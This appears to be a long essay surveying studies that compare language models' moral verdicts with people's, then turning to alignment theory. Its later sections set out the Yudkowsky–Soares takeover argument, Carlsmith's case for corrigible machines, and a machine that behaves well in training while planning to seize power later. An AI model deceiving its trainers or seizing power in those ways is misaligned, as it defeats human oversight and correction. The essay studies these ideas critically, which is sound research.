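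Russo and colleagues tested ten models on their 1,618 Reddit dilemmas to measure how much variety the models' verdicts lacked. For each dilemma, they compared the share of people who called the act acceptable with the share of model runs that did. OpenAI's models did best, with an average gap of 0.25, followed by Anthropic's Claude models at 0.28. Pooling the answers of several models reduced the gap to 0.22, but asking a model to answer as a person of a particular age and gender did not help. On dilemmas where people split almost evenly, the gap was about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.3 for the pool. Even the best models often gave a single verdict on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

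A larger gap between models and people on hard dilemmas doesn't by itself show that models understand those dilemmas less well, because a model that always gave the majority's verdict would produce much the same pattern. If 95 per cent of people agree about a dilemma, that model's gap is 0.05, and if 55 per cent agree, its gap is 0.45. It understands both dilemmas equally well, in the sense that it picks the more popular answer each time, but its answers don't vary as people's do.

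Part of the gap may also come from how Russo and colleagues prepared the dilemmas. Because models are trained on Reddit data, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in more neutral language, and they kept only the 7.2 per cent of posts that the model never recognised as coming from the forum. This was a good precaution against memorised answers, but the commenters had judged the original posts, and a retelling can leave out details that affected their judgement, such as a sneering remark.

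*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025; final version June 2026) compares people's and models' answers more fairly, because both worked from the same descriptions. In each of 14 scenarios, two patients need the only available kidney. The descriptions give each patient's age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependants. The patients differ in only one of these respects in nine scenarios, and in two or more in the other five. People's choices came from an earlier experiment, and the researchers put the whole series to each model 60 times.

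Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They matched people less well on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer dependants, whereas most people chose the patient with more. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more when nothing else differed, but departed from people's choices when the patients' ages and drinking differed too. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, an article for Penn State University, quotes the study's leader, Hadi Hosseini, as saying that the models fixate on a single factor such as drinking. This would be hard to detect from simple cases, because a model that always chose the lighter drinker would agree with most people whenever drinking was the only difference. The same model would give the kidney to a 90-year-old who doesn't drink ahead of a young mother who has one drink a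 day.

Across the 14 scenarios, 17.31 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.24 per cent for Llama-3.3 to 6.19 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This gap may partly reflect that a crowd should vary more than a single program. In another test, the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, which people often chose and the models almost never did. Variation within a crowd doesn't explain that difference, because one person can be undecided on her own.

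### Attempts to narrow the gap

Both groups of researchers also tried to make the models more like people. Dickerson and colleagues trained models further on a small number of human decisions, adjusting only a small set of extra parameters. After this training, the models matched people's choices much better and expressed indecision more often, but their uncertainty still did not fully resemble people's.

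Russo and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the model. They collected the values that people mention when explaining their verdicts, and worked out how often each value comes up in each type of dilemma, such as quarrels about money. Before each run, they draw a few values at random in roughly those proportions and prompt the model to reason from them. For the brother who would not pay for the wedding, one run might start from generosity and family harmony and the next from independence, so the verdicts would differ for roughly the same reasons that people's do. They report that this improved the match with people by 64.3 per cent. Reducing a gap of 0.25 by that much would leave about 0.09, which is close to the gap that chance alone produces between two groups of commenters.

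These results are encouraging, but in both cases the researchers supplied the information about how people's judgements differ. Neither result shows that a model can predict which dilemmas divide people without that information. The kidney scenarios are also so simple that a formula with three weights, one each for age, drinking and dependants, might predict people's choices quite well. Further training may have taught the models little more than those weights.

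### Larger models and American opinion

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that larger and more capable models matched human moral judgements less closely. One would expect the reverse if models were simply imperfect learners of human morality. The study covers 21 models from six developers, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model rated 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same descriptions for a paper published in 2015.

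The descriptions follow moral foundations theory, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's proposal that moral intuitions come in a few basic kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In a loyalty example, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In an authority example, a girl takes the car after her father has forbidden it. The models ranked the kinds of wrong in roughly the same order as people did, but on average they judged offences against care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans had, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The difference was largest for loyalty. The theory predicts this pattern for political liberals.

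Kirgis then reduced each model's ratings to a single point on a two-dimensional chart, which also showed the American average. For almost every developer, the larger and newer models were further from the American average than the smaller and older ones. Each time, the shift was towards care and fairness and away from loyalty and authority.

Size may not be the cause, because a developer's larger models are usually its newer ones and have often had different post-training. A two-dimensional chart also leaves out some of the differences between the ratings, and the Americans gave theirs about ten years before the models did. Kirgis calls the results preliminary and asks for more questions and more human samples. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites a contrary finding from a 2024 study by Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues, in which larger models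 matched people's moral and political values more closely.

A capable model might also judge acts differently from Americans even if it could predict their judgements exactly. Kirgis asked the models how wrong each act was, rather than how wrong an average American would find it, so the results measure the models' own verdicts and do not show how well they could have predicted people's.

### The same verdict for different reasons

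In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) used more recent models than the other studies here, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, and compared the models' reasons as well as their verdicts. They selected 500 short items from ETHICS, the collection of moral examples that Karpov and colleagues used in their brain-scan experiment. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. The three leading models gave the majority's verdict between 88.3 and 88.9 per cent of the time. Pairs of human judges agreed 88.1 per cent of the time, so on verdicts alone the models did about as well as could be expected.

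Size helped only some of the smaller models. Agreement rose from 78.5 per cent for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to 85.9 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter version, but it hardly changed between two similar sizes of GaMS, a family of models built for Slovene.

For three of the five kinds of item, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list. For an ordinary wrong, they could pick several principles, such as harm, promise-keeping or respect. The researchers scored the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both picked by the number at least one of them picked. If Ana picks harm and promise-keeping and a model picks harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33. For the rest of these items, each judge picked one reason, and the score is how often two judges picked the same one.

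| Reasons given for | People with each other | Leading models with each other | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs (principles) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Duties and excuses (principles) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Duties and excuses (what is wrong with the excuse) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Justice (why a claim is fair or unfair) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

On everyday wrongs, a person's reasons overlap with a model's by 0.35 (last column), which Machidon and colleagues emphasise is low, and with another person's by only 0.42 (first column). Most of the distance between people and models therefore also exists between people. Differences between people make the middle column harder to explain, because the leading models resemble one another far more than people do. This suggests that the models share a way of justifying verdicts that no group of people would agree on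 so readily.

In items about duties, the leading models also choose "morally wrong" more often than people do. In one item, a driver is asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and answers that he isn't, because he stole the car. The people and the models all reject this excuse, but two of the three people said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Over all the items about duties, people's most common choice was "irrelevant", at 37.9 per cent, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. People cited promise-keeping more often than any other principle in these cases, and the models cited it much less than people did.

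The thief's excuse is both irrelevant and morally alarming, but the form allowed only one answer, so the models may have detected the irrelevance and given the theft more weight. Changing the excuse to "No, because I borrowed this car" would test this. The new excuse is just as irrelevant, so people should still reject it, but a model that had rejected the original only because of the theft might accept it. Machidon and colleagues used the ETHICS items unchanged, so they compared the reasons that people and models give but did not test what their verdicts depend on.

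In some justice cases, the models and the human judges differed in their verdicts as well as their reasons. In one case, a man says he deserves his customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three human judges found this reasonable, but the leading models did not, apparently because the customer had never agreed to recommend him. There were only three judges, all from a broadly Central European background, so judges from elsewhere might have agreed with the models.

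Russo and colleagues found a similar narrowness when they compared models with a much larger group of people. They sorted the values mentioned in explanations of verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas into 60 types. The models' ten most common types accounted for 81.6 per cent of the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common accounted for 35.2 per cent. Nine types appeared in both lists. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's.

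### Verdicts that shift for no good reason

The models that Schröder and colleagues tested often ignored a morally relevant change, but models can also react to irrelevant details. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short passages in front of moral questions. A pleasant passage might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The question then described a later event on which the passage had no bearing. The researchers removed anything serious enough to be an excuse, such as a death in the family.

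One study tested GPT-4.1 and three much smaller models. In 687 of the questions, one option was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver instead of ignoring him. After an unpleasant passage, Llama-3.2, a model with only 3 billion parameters, was on average over 30 per cent less likely to choose the better option.

This figure compares the unpleasant passages with no passage at all, and every kind of passage made Llama's choices worse, even the cheerful ones. Compared with neutral passages, the unpleasant ones reduced the probability of the better choice by at most a little over 10 per cent in any model. So most of Llama's fall came from having extra text in front of the question, whatever its mood. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was much steadier. Unpleasant passages made it somewhat less likely to choose the better option in the clear cases, but they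 made no significant difference on two other sets of questions, about everyday acts and Reddit quarrels.

The smaller models changed their verdicts on other people too. After reading an unpleasant passage, the small Qwen3 model was over 20 per cent more likely to call an everyday act wrong than with no passage, and over 15 per cent more likely than after a neutral one. Photographs of pleasant and unpleasant things had similar but much weaker effects. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and made two of them worse. Letting a model reason at length before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen3 reasoned that somebody with a messy roommate might be in a bad mood, and treated this as evidence of what he would do.

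That line of reasoning suggests that the model was predicting behaviour when it had been asked to choose. A person who has had a horrible morning is probably a little less likely to help a stranger, and a good predictor of people should account for this. If so, the model's answer reflects something true about people, even though few would accept a bad smell as a reason to leave an injured man in the road.

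People can also be swayed by their surroundings. Shaw and colleagues mention experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. In others, a disgusting smell was associated with lower approval of gay marriage. Some philosophers conclude that circumstances explain behaviour better than character does, while critics question whether the experiments are sound. These results don't show whether models are more easily swayed than people, because most of them concern real smells and real helping, and Shaw and colleagues did not give their passages to human participants. A person who read about a foul smell would presumably still say that one should help the victim of a hit-and-run.

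Schröder and colleagues report one direct comparison, a 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues in which changing the framing of a scenario shifted the models' moral judgements more than people's. But those models were from the GPT-3.5 family, and the results for GPT-4.1 suggest that susceptibility to irrelevant text may have fallen since.

### Three explanations for the differences

A language model's moral verdict may differ from people's for at least three reasons. This kind of model may be unable to match human judgement, whatever data it learns from. The text it learned from may misrepresent people's views. Or its developers may have trained it to differ, either on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Suppose a chatbot never condemns the brother who would not pay for the wedding, although 30% of people do. The model may be unable to represent minority opinions. The people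 who condemn him may rarely write about such things online. Or the model may have learned both opinions, and later training for consistent, agreeable answers suppressed the less common one.

The best way to tell these apart is to test the same model before and after post-training, then give it better human data and test it again:

| If the explanation is that | the base model should | and more suitable human data should |
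|---|---|---|
| the learner can't match people | already differ from people | make little difference |
| the text misrepresents people | already differ from people | bring it closer |
| post-training made it differ | match people better than the chatbot does | bring the chatbot closer again |

Most of the studies above tested only finished chatbots, so they can't identify the cause. Kirgis acknowledges this limit when discussing the drift away from American opinion. Each developer's models tended to resemble one another, as one would expect if post-training were responsible, but developers also choose their own pretraining text. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, and that developers train for honesty. For example, the employee who jokes about his company's bad year is being candid, even if he is disloyal. The suggestion is plausible and could be tested by checking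 whether base models judge him more harshly than chatbots do.

Attempts to improve models bear on the first explanation. If a small number of human decisions brings a model's choices about kidneys close to people's, the model was able to make those choices all along. But the result fits the second and third explanations equally well, because extra human data would help in either case. Centaur's results are less hopeful. After training on ten million human answers, it was no better at noticing altered meanings than Llama-3.1, the model it was built from. This could be a limit of the learner, or few of the 160 experiments may have taught it anything about such changes.

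Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical argument for the first explanation. Iris van Rooij and colleagues have proved that no practical method can use observed behaviour alone to find a model that responds as people do to every possible input. Any trained model must therefore respond differently from people to some inputs. The proof doesn't show whether those include questions about promises and prisoners or only inputs that nobody would ever give the model. People would fail the same standard, since nobody can predict every response of even their closest friend.

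There are good reasons to believe the second explanation, but few direct tests of it. Much of the text that models learn from is in English, and Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that this skews models towards the values of rich Western societies. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories of good behaviour under strain may be rare in the training text, while people often describe a terrible day to excuse what they did next. If so, a model could learn from genuine records that bad smells lead to bad conduct. To test this, researchers would have to train two models on different text and ask both the same moral questions, which none of these studies does.

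Two groups of researchers have looked directly at what post-training changes. Yu and colleagues studied seven base models, each paired with the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. They examined the models' internal activity rather than their verdicts. In every base model, and for each of five moral foundations such as care or authority, they found a pattern of activity that was stronger for Reddit posts people had labelled with that foundation than for other posts. The models had therefore learned to distinguish these kinds of moral concern before post-training. Some of the differences were slight, however. The researchers required only that the pattern rank a post labelled with the foundation above one without that label more than 55 per cent of the time, and guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

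Post-training then changed these patterns differently across models. It made care more distinct in the smaller Llama model and sanctity more distinct in Mistral. It made all five foundations less distinct in the smallest Qwen model and left the larger Llama almost unchanged. The patterns evidently affect what a model says, because artificially strengthening one moved the model's answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected direction in 68 of 70 tests. The study therefore makes the third explanation credible, since developers can alter an existing moral structure. But a model could distinguish care from authority clearly and still weigh them unlike any human, so the study doesn't show whether the base models' verdicts were closer to people's.

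*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) gives the third explanation its most direct support. Its conclusion, stated in the title, is about resemblance to people in general, and moral judgements could be an exception. Almeida and colleagues had expected the reverse in 2023, reasoning that training a model on people's ratings should, if anything, make it more like people. But people may reward an assistant for being unlike themselves. A faithful imitation of a crowd of commenters would sulk and judge people inconsistently, yet hardly anyone would give a high rating to a chatbot that did either.

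The effect of post-training also seems to vary between models. When Shaw and colleagues compared models with and without instruction training, the trained versions of Llama and Qwen were sometimes more sensitive to irrelevant passages, but this did not hold for every family. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models whether to report a crime, varying the crime's severity and how close the criminal is to the person deciding. It compares OLMo models post-trained to follow instructions with ones post-trained to reason at length, and finds that some versions follow predicted human behaviour less closely than others. It includes no base models, because they don't follow instructions consistently enough for the test.

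That practical difficulty probably explains why so few studies compare verdicts before and after post-training. But researchers can get a verdict from a base model that doesn't follow instructions by reading the probabilities it assigns to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". They could do this for all 1,618 Reddit dilemmas, then repeat it with the chatbot built from the same base model. If the base model assigned "unacceptable" a probability of about 0.3 for the brother and the chatbot assigned it almost none, then the base model had learned the view of the people who condemned him, and post-training had removed that view from the chatbot's answers.

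## How human a machine's moral judgement needs to be

If post-training stops a chatbot from ever condemning the man who refused to lend his brother money, its judgements will match people's less closely, but it may still be the better adviser. It would mislead someone who wants to know what the public thinks, because it would leave out the 30 per cent who condemned him, but someone who wants help with a family quarrel may care more about good judgement than about an accurate picture of public opinion.

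### Faithful copies of bad judges

A commenter on Wyeth's plan for imitating a person said he would fear faithful copies of some of his religious ancestors as much as any rogue machine, if the copies had enough power. He thought some of these ancestors might have been willing to control people's minds, and he mentioned preachers who seemed suspiciously pleased that hell existed. A cruel copy could even do more harm than an alien machine, because a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to keep its victims alive and suffering.

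Wyeth answered that he would emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones could band together and enforce norms against the rest, as people do now. This plan depends on nobody becoming much more powerful than the others. Another commenter feared that someone with a private server could do whatever he liked to the copies on it, because they would be unable to rebel.

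Whole societies can also be bad judges. The philosopher John Rawls suggested in 1951 that ethics could start by looking for patterns in many people's moral opinions. By 1971 he had added constraints from theory, so that the requirements of justice sometimes override popular beliefs, although common sense can also override theory. Stanford University's *Benchmarking agents*, a set of teaching slides, uses Rawls's account to describe Delphi, a program that learned common-sense morality from a large collection of people's judgements. Delphi's training covers only the first half of Rawls's process, because it includes no way to identify which popular beliefs to reject.

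People have often argued one another out of popular beliefs, and a learner can be trained on the writings of abolitionists as well as those of slaveholders. A machine that reproduced how people criticise their morals, as well as the morals themselves, might improve on the society it learned from. But argument has also led people to terrible beliefs, so someone would still have to judge which changes were improvements.

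### Whether a blend is anyone's judgement

The mix of moral views a machine learns from many people may be inconsistent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl discuss Dana, who went to a concert when she was supposed to be helping a friend move house. They agree that she acted wrongly only if she had promised to help and had no good excuse. Ben thinks she had a good excuse because her sister was singing. Carl thinks what she said was too casual to count as a promise.

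| | Did she promise? | Did she lack a good excuse? | Did she act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A machine that learned the majority's answer to each question would output both that Dana broke a promise without a good excuse and that Dana did nothing wrong. Together, those answers contradict the one principle all three people accept. Averages can also mislead. If half of a population thinks eating meat is perfectly fine and half thinks it is a grave wrong, the average rating is "moderately wrong", which may be nobody's opinion.

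A good predictor can avoid the contradiction by modelling the three people's views separately, as a base model may do when it continues text by different writers. But a chatbot has to answer each user as a single speaker, so its training has to favour some of those views over others.

Language models sometimes favour moral views that differ from the public's. Shi and Scherrer report in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) that models tended to agree with people about clear cases and that most were uncertain about ambiguous ones. However, a few large commercial models shared clear preferences about the ambiguous cases. Those models are old now, but the result is evidence against the hope that learning from everybody will make a machine neutral on disputed questions.

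Other views may hardly appear at all. Researchers from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities tested 14 models on hundreds of ethical questions from ChatGPT conversations and from members of various faiths, and surveyed 1,125 Americans. According to Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism*, many of the Americans expected an AI to acknowledge religious viewpoints on ethical questions, but most of the models rarely did. When responding to people thinking of changing their religion, the models encouraged agnosticism in 70 per cent of cases, Catholicism in 61 per cent and joining the Jehovah's Witnesses in 3.1 per cent.

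All four universities have religious ties, and the survey covered only one country. An adviser who doesn't know a user's faith may also be right to leave religion out. Still, human writing is full of religion, so its absence from the models' answers probably comes more from post-training than from their pretraining data.

### Standards that developers choose

Developers sometimes openly depart from human norms. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude that describes the character the company wants the model to have. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that the constitution calls for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those of ordinary human ethics. For example, most people think it kind to praise a disappointing present, but a model with a much stricter standard would presumably have to find something true to say.

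Claude could refuse to tell white lies and still judge them as people do. A tennis umpire may see nothing wrong with players buying lunch for their friends, yet refuse lunch from a player because of his job. Similarly, Claude could agree that Maria's white lie to Rita was harmless while declining to tell one itself. One reason to hold Claude to a different standard is that Maria's lie affects one friendship, while a chatbot that routinely told such lies would flatter millions of people, none of whom could rely on its praise.

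Models behave quite differently depending on which company made them. For Philosophy Bench (2026), Benedict Brady gave models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI 100 everyday scenarios that raise an ethical problem. In one, a vice-president of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor tries to get a minor into a cancer study by bypassing the protocol. Three models (Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored by majority vote whether each response leaned towards consequentialism (judging acts by their outcomes) or deontology (judging them by duties such as keeping promises).

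The recent Claude models were the most deontological. Opus 4.7 carried out only 24 per cent of the requests that would have broken a duty, and Claude differed most from the other models over honesty, preferring to refuse a task rather than lie. Grok 4.2, from xAI, was the most consequentialist and carried out requests that other models refused, with little reflection on whether they were right. OpenAI's GPT-5 models had the lowest error rate, 12.8 per cent, but they largely avoided moral language and relied on what the user wanted. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach the most when its instructions favoured one theory or the other. All these models learned from human text, much of it probably the same, so post-training probably explains most of the differences.

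Using models as judges weakens these results. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored responses that included their own, and xAI had no model on the panel. A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If each judge misclassifies 10 per cent of responses, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 3 per cent of the time:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If all three judges make the same mistakes, their majority verdict is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single judge's. Machidon and colleagues found that leading models justify their verdicts in much more similar ways than people do, so the models could plausibly share mistakes too.

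The labels are also questionable. A consequentialist might well refuse to hand over the customer data, because a leak could hurt thousands of people. Grok's tendency to comply may be obedience, which has little to do with weighing outcomes. Because the scores compare models with one another, they don't show which company's model judges most like a person.

A biased model judge does more damage when developers use it to train other models. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) studies the biases of models that answer, judge or debate questions on which people disagree. It notes that developers increasingly use models in place of people when aligning other models. If a judge has an odd view of broken promises, a model trained on its judgements may learn that view.

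*EigenBench* (2025) also relies on models as judges, but does not assume that its questions have correct answers. Many models judge one another's responses, and the method combines their judgements into a weighted average. When the researchers prompted the models to play different characters, the prompt explained most of the variation in the scores, and the underlying model only a small part. Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions may therefore have as much influence over its apparent values as the company that trained it.

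### How a near miss could be fatal

A developer who has chosen a good standard still has to make a machine keep to it, and may not quite succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a slight difference between a machine's values and ours would be disastrous if the machine were powerful enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who criticises their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a long essay, takes their argument to be roughly this:

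1. Training rewards behaviour, and a tangle of strange motives can produce the rewarded behaviour as well as human motives can.
2. A machine built by current methods will therefore probably have strange motives, and the world it wants most will be worthless to people.
3. At least one of its many wants will be open-ended, so it could always use a little more matter and energy.
4. A superintelligence would be able to take what it wanted.
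5. So it would take over the world and make it worthless to people.

A slight difference in values could matter a great deal if a machine had the power to remake the world. Maria and Rita have different values and get on well, but neither of them has that power. Suppose people measure how good a life is by multiplying its comfort by its freedom, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and a machine cares only about comfort.

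| Option | Comfort | Freedom | Value to people | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary life | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The same life with a better job | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Permanent sedation in a warm bed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The machine chooses as people would while only the first two options are available, but once it is powerful enough to sedate everybody, it chooses the option people value least.

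This result depends on people multiplying comfort by freedom. If they averaged the two instead, sedation would score 0.5, the same as an ordinary life, and they would lose much less from the machine's choice. The argument is therefore strongest if the machine lacks a value that nothing else can replace. Freedom may be such a value, but a world without music could still be good.

Yudkowsky has said that current technology is too crude to produce even a machine that cares about love and happiness but not about music and freedom. He expects developers to produce a machine whose aims seem roughly right in training but lead to very different outcomes once it can pursue them without limit.

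Some people who share his view add that experience corrects false beliefs but not wrong aims. A machine with false beliefs about chemistry will spoil its experiments, but a machine can do chemistry well without caring about Maria. Critics reply that trainers can penalise bad conduct just as they penalise false beliefs. If a machine learns "don't lie" so rigidly that, in a training example, it gives away someone hiding from the Nazis, the trainers can correct it. However, they can only correct conduct that they can see and evaluate.

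### Carlsmith's case for safe behaviour without human motives

Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote his essay, accepts much of the argument. He thinks the motives of machines built by current methods may well be alien, meaning not built from human concepts. By this definition, a machine devoted to paperclips would have human-like motives if its concept of a paperclip matched ours. He also accepts that a machine with slightly wrong long-term aims would ruin the world if it pursued them hard enough.

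Carlsmith denies that people need to build an AI they could safely leave to run the future without correcting it. Yudkowsky calls such an AI sovereign and distinguishes it from a corrigible one, which is safe although its values are imperfect. Carlsmith wants something close to the second kind, which would follow instructions and let people switch it off. As he understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is the better goal for now but expect the attempt to fail. Carlsmith adds that even a machine with perfect aims would have a reason to seize power, because it could do more good with it. Giving a machine the right aims would therefore not be enough to keep people in charge.

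Carlsmith would rely on motives that concern the machine's own acts more than their outcomes. A machine that aimed to minimize the total number of lies might tell one now to prevent five later. If it instead rejected any act that was a lie, it would refuse to tell this one, even if it could foresee telling five others as a result.

A motive of this kind might work even if it were not quite human. Carlsmith imagines a machine that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If none of those cases gives the machine a chance to seize power, schmonesty may protect people as well as honesty would. Two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases without either being likely to commit fraud. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would, yet they recognise cats in new photographs reliably enough to be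 useful.

A program that sorts photographs of cats from other photographs needs a less precise concept of a cat than one that has to design the most catlike image possible. Carlsmith thinks refusing to seize power is more like sorting, because the machine only has to recognise certain acts and reject them. Shaping the whole future according to the machine's values is more like designing the image, and small errors in those values matter much more.

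Carlsmith thinks the disagreement comes down to the premise that a powerful machine's motives must be "exactly right". As he reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence will have so many easy routes to power that any ambition at all would make it take one. He thinks an aversion to certain acts, or to the risk of failing, could outweigh a machine's ambition, especially if the machine is only moderately capable and people restrict its opportunities. A machine that would behave oddly in some imaginable situation would not necessarily behave catastrophically in the situations it actually meets.

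Whether he is right depends on where the machine's judgement differs from ours. If its idea of theft differed only for abandoned umbrellas, nobody would worry. But Leo's Rule B also agrees with the ordinary rule throughout training, and it allows exactly the thefts that nobody could discover. Trainers can correct only the mistakes they discover, so this kind of difference is more likely to remain after training than one about umbrellas.

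Carlsmith is very worried about a deliberate form of this, in which a machine behaves well during training because it plans to seize power later. As he says, nobody suspects an image classifier of trying to deceive its makers, so the comparison with cat pictures is not reassuring on this point.

He also admits that rules about acts can fail even without deception in training. A machine that refuses to lie might find a way to take over without lying. A large enough prize will outweigh a weak motive to be honest, but a machine that treats honesty as an absolute rule may be too cautious to be useful. This conflict between getting results and respecting limits is central to Byrnes's argument that a search for results is ruthless unless something restrains it.

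Carlsmith's main evidence that such motives can work is that chatbots of the time followed instructions fairly well, even in situations somewhat unlike their training. He argues that anyone who treats strange AI behaviour as a bad sign should count good behaviour in new situations as a good sign. That is fair, but those chatbots had few chances to gain much by misbehaving, so their record is better evidence about how future machines will handle unfamiliar requests than about what they would do with an opportunity to take over.

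Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make a machine's behaviour harder to predict. If a machine understood honesty exactly as Maria does, people could often guess what it would do in a new case by asking themselves what she would do. If it cared about schmonesty instead, they would have to find out by experiment, and they can't safely test whether it would take over the world by giving it a real chance to. Carlsmith says that relying on a superintelligence with such motives would be extremely dangerous. He hopes that less capable machines can help researchers find another way to build a superintelligence.

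For his purposes, human-like grounds are useful mainly because people know them well. For example, centuries of experience have taught people a good deal about when an honest official is likely to take a bribe, but they have no such experience with schmonesty.

### Wei Dai and Wyeth on what makes an answer right

How closely a machine has to resemble Maria may also depend on what makes a moral answer right for her. Wyeth suspects that, for nearly everyone, only an emulation could be a perfectly aligned successor. In the comments on Wyeth's essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai suspected that this view rested on an assumption about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true.

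He contrasted two positions on which there are no facts about what everyone should value. On the first, there are still facts about how to turn a person's emotions, drives and conflicting intuitions into consistent preferences. On the second, there are no such facts either, so a person can only think about what she wants until she makes up her mind, in a way that depends on her own psychology.

Suppose Maria believes that she and her brother should have shared their mother's things equally, but also that the piano should have gone to whoever loved it most. One position is that there is a correct way to resolve this conflict, which a machine of any design could discover and apply to her. Another is that the answer is whatever Maria would decide after enough reflection, so finding it may require letting her do the reflecting or running a program that thinks as she does.

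Wei Dai pointed out that if there are facts to discover, they might even be a reason not to copy a human. An emulation of Maria would inherit her limitations as well as her values. If resolving the conflict correctly took philosophical work that she was unable or unwilling to do, the emulation might never do it, while a non-human reasoner might. Similarly, if some moral truths held for every reasoner, a copied slaveholder might defend slavery indefinitely, while a machine with no stake in the matter might see that he was wrong. But the machine might see this without caring, just as psychopaths seem to know most ordinary moral verdicts without being much moved by them.

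Wyeth replied that the second position is basically right. He said a person's values may be about as complicated as her whole mind, so working them out exactly more or less means running her mind. He made a partial exception for people such as strict preference utilitarians, whose main aim of satisfying everyone's preferences is much simpler than they are. But even they usually care a little more about themselves and those close to them, which makes their values complicated again.

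Wyeth also doubted that a person's reflection always leads to the same conclusions, and guessed that they depend on her surroundings. This makes it hard to use an emulation to find out what Maria really values. If she would forgive her brother after a quiet year by the sea but not after a year of quarrelling with him, an emulation could show both results but not which one should count.

Wei Dai then asked whether it was acceptable to base a plan for AI on a metaethical assumption when philosophers disagree so widely and are unlikely to settle the question in time. Wyeth replied that his plan didn't depend on such an assumption. If some of the emulations could work out their values, or build a machine that could, they would have plenty of time to do so once the immediate danger from AI had passed. At worst, he said, people would have to choose the first emulations carefully for their philosophical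 ability.

Wei Dai replied that a group chosen for philosophical ability would not represent humanity's views, because that ability tends to go with atheism. He also feared that emulations with mistaken values might do terrible things with the resources of entire galaxies. Wyeth shared that fear but thought good government could prevent the worst. He was less concerned about wasting 10 or 20 per cent of what the future could hold, and wrote, "I'm trying not to die here." Wei Dai would rather pause AI until people understand how to make reliable progress in philosophy, and then build an assistant that is very good at it.

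The metaethical disagreement matters much less for a machine that only gives advice. Both positions are compatible with ordinary verdicts on theft and broken promises, and a user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about her brother. But if a machine or a group of emulations had permanent control of the future, nobody could correct its mistakes.
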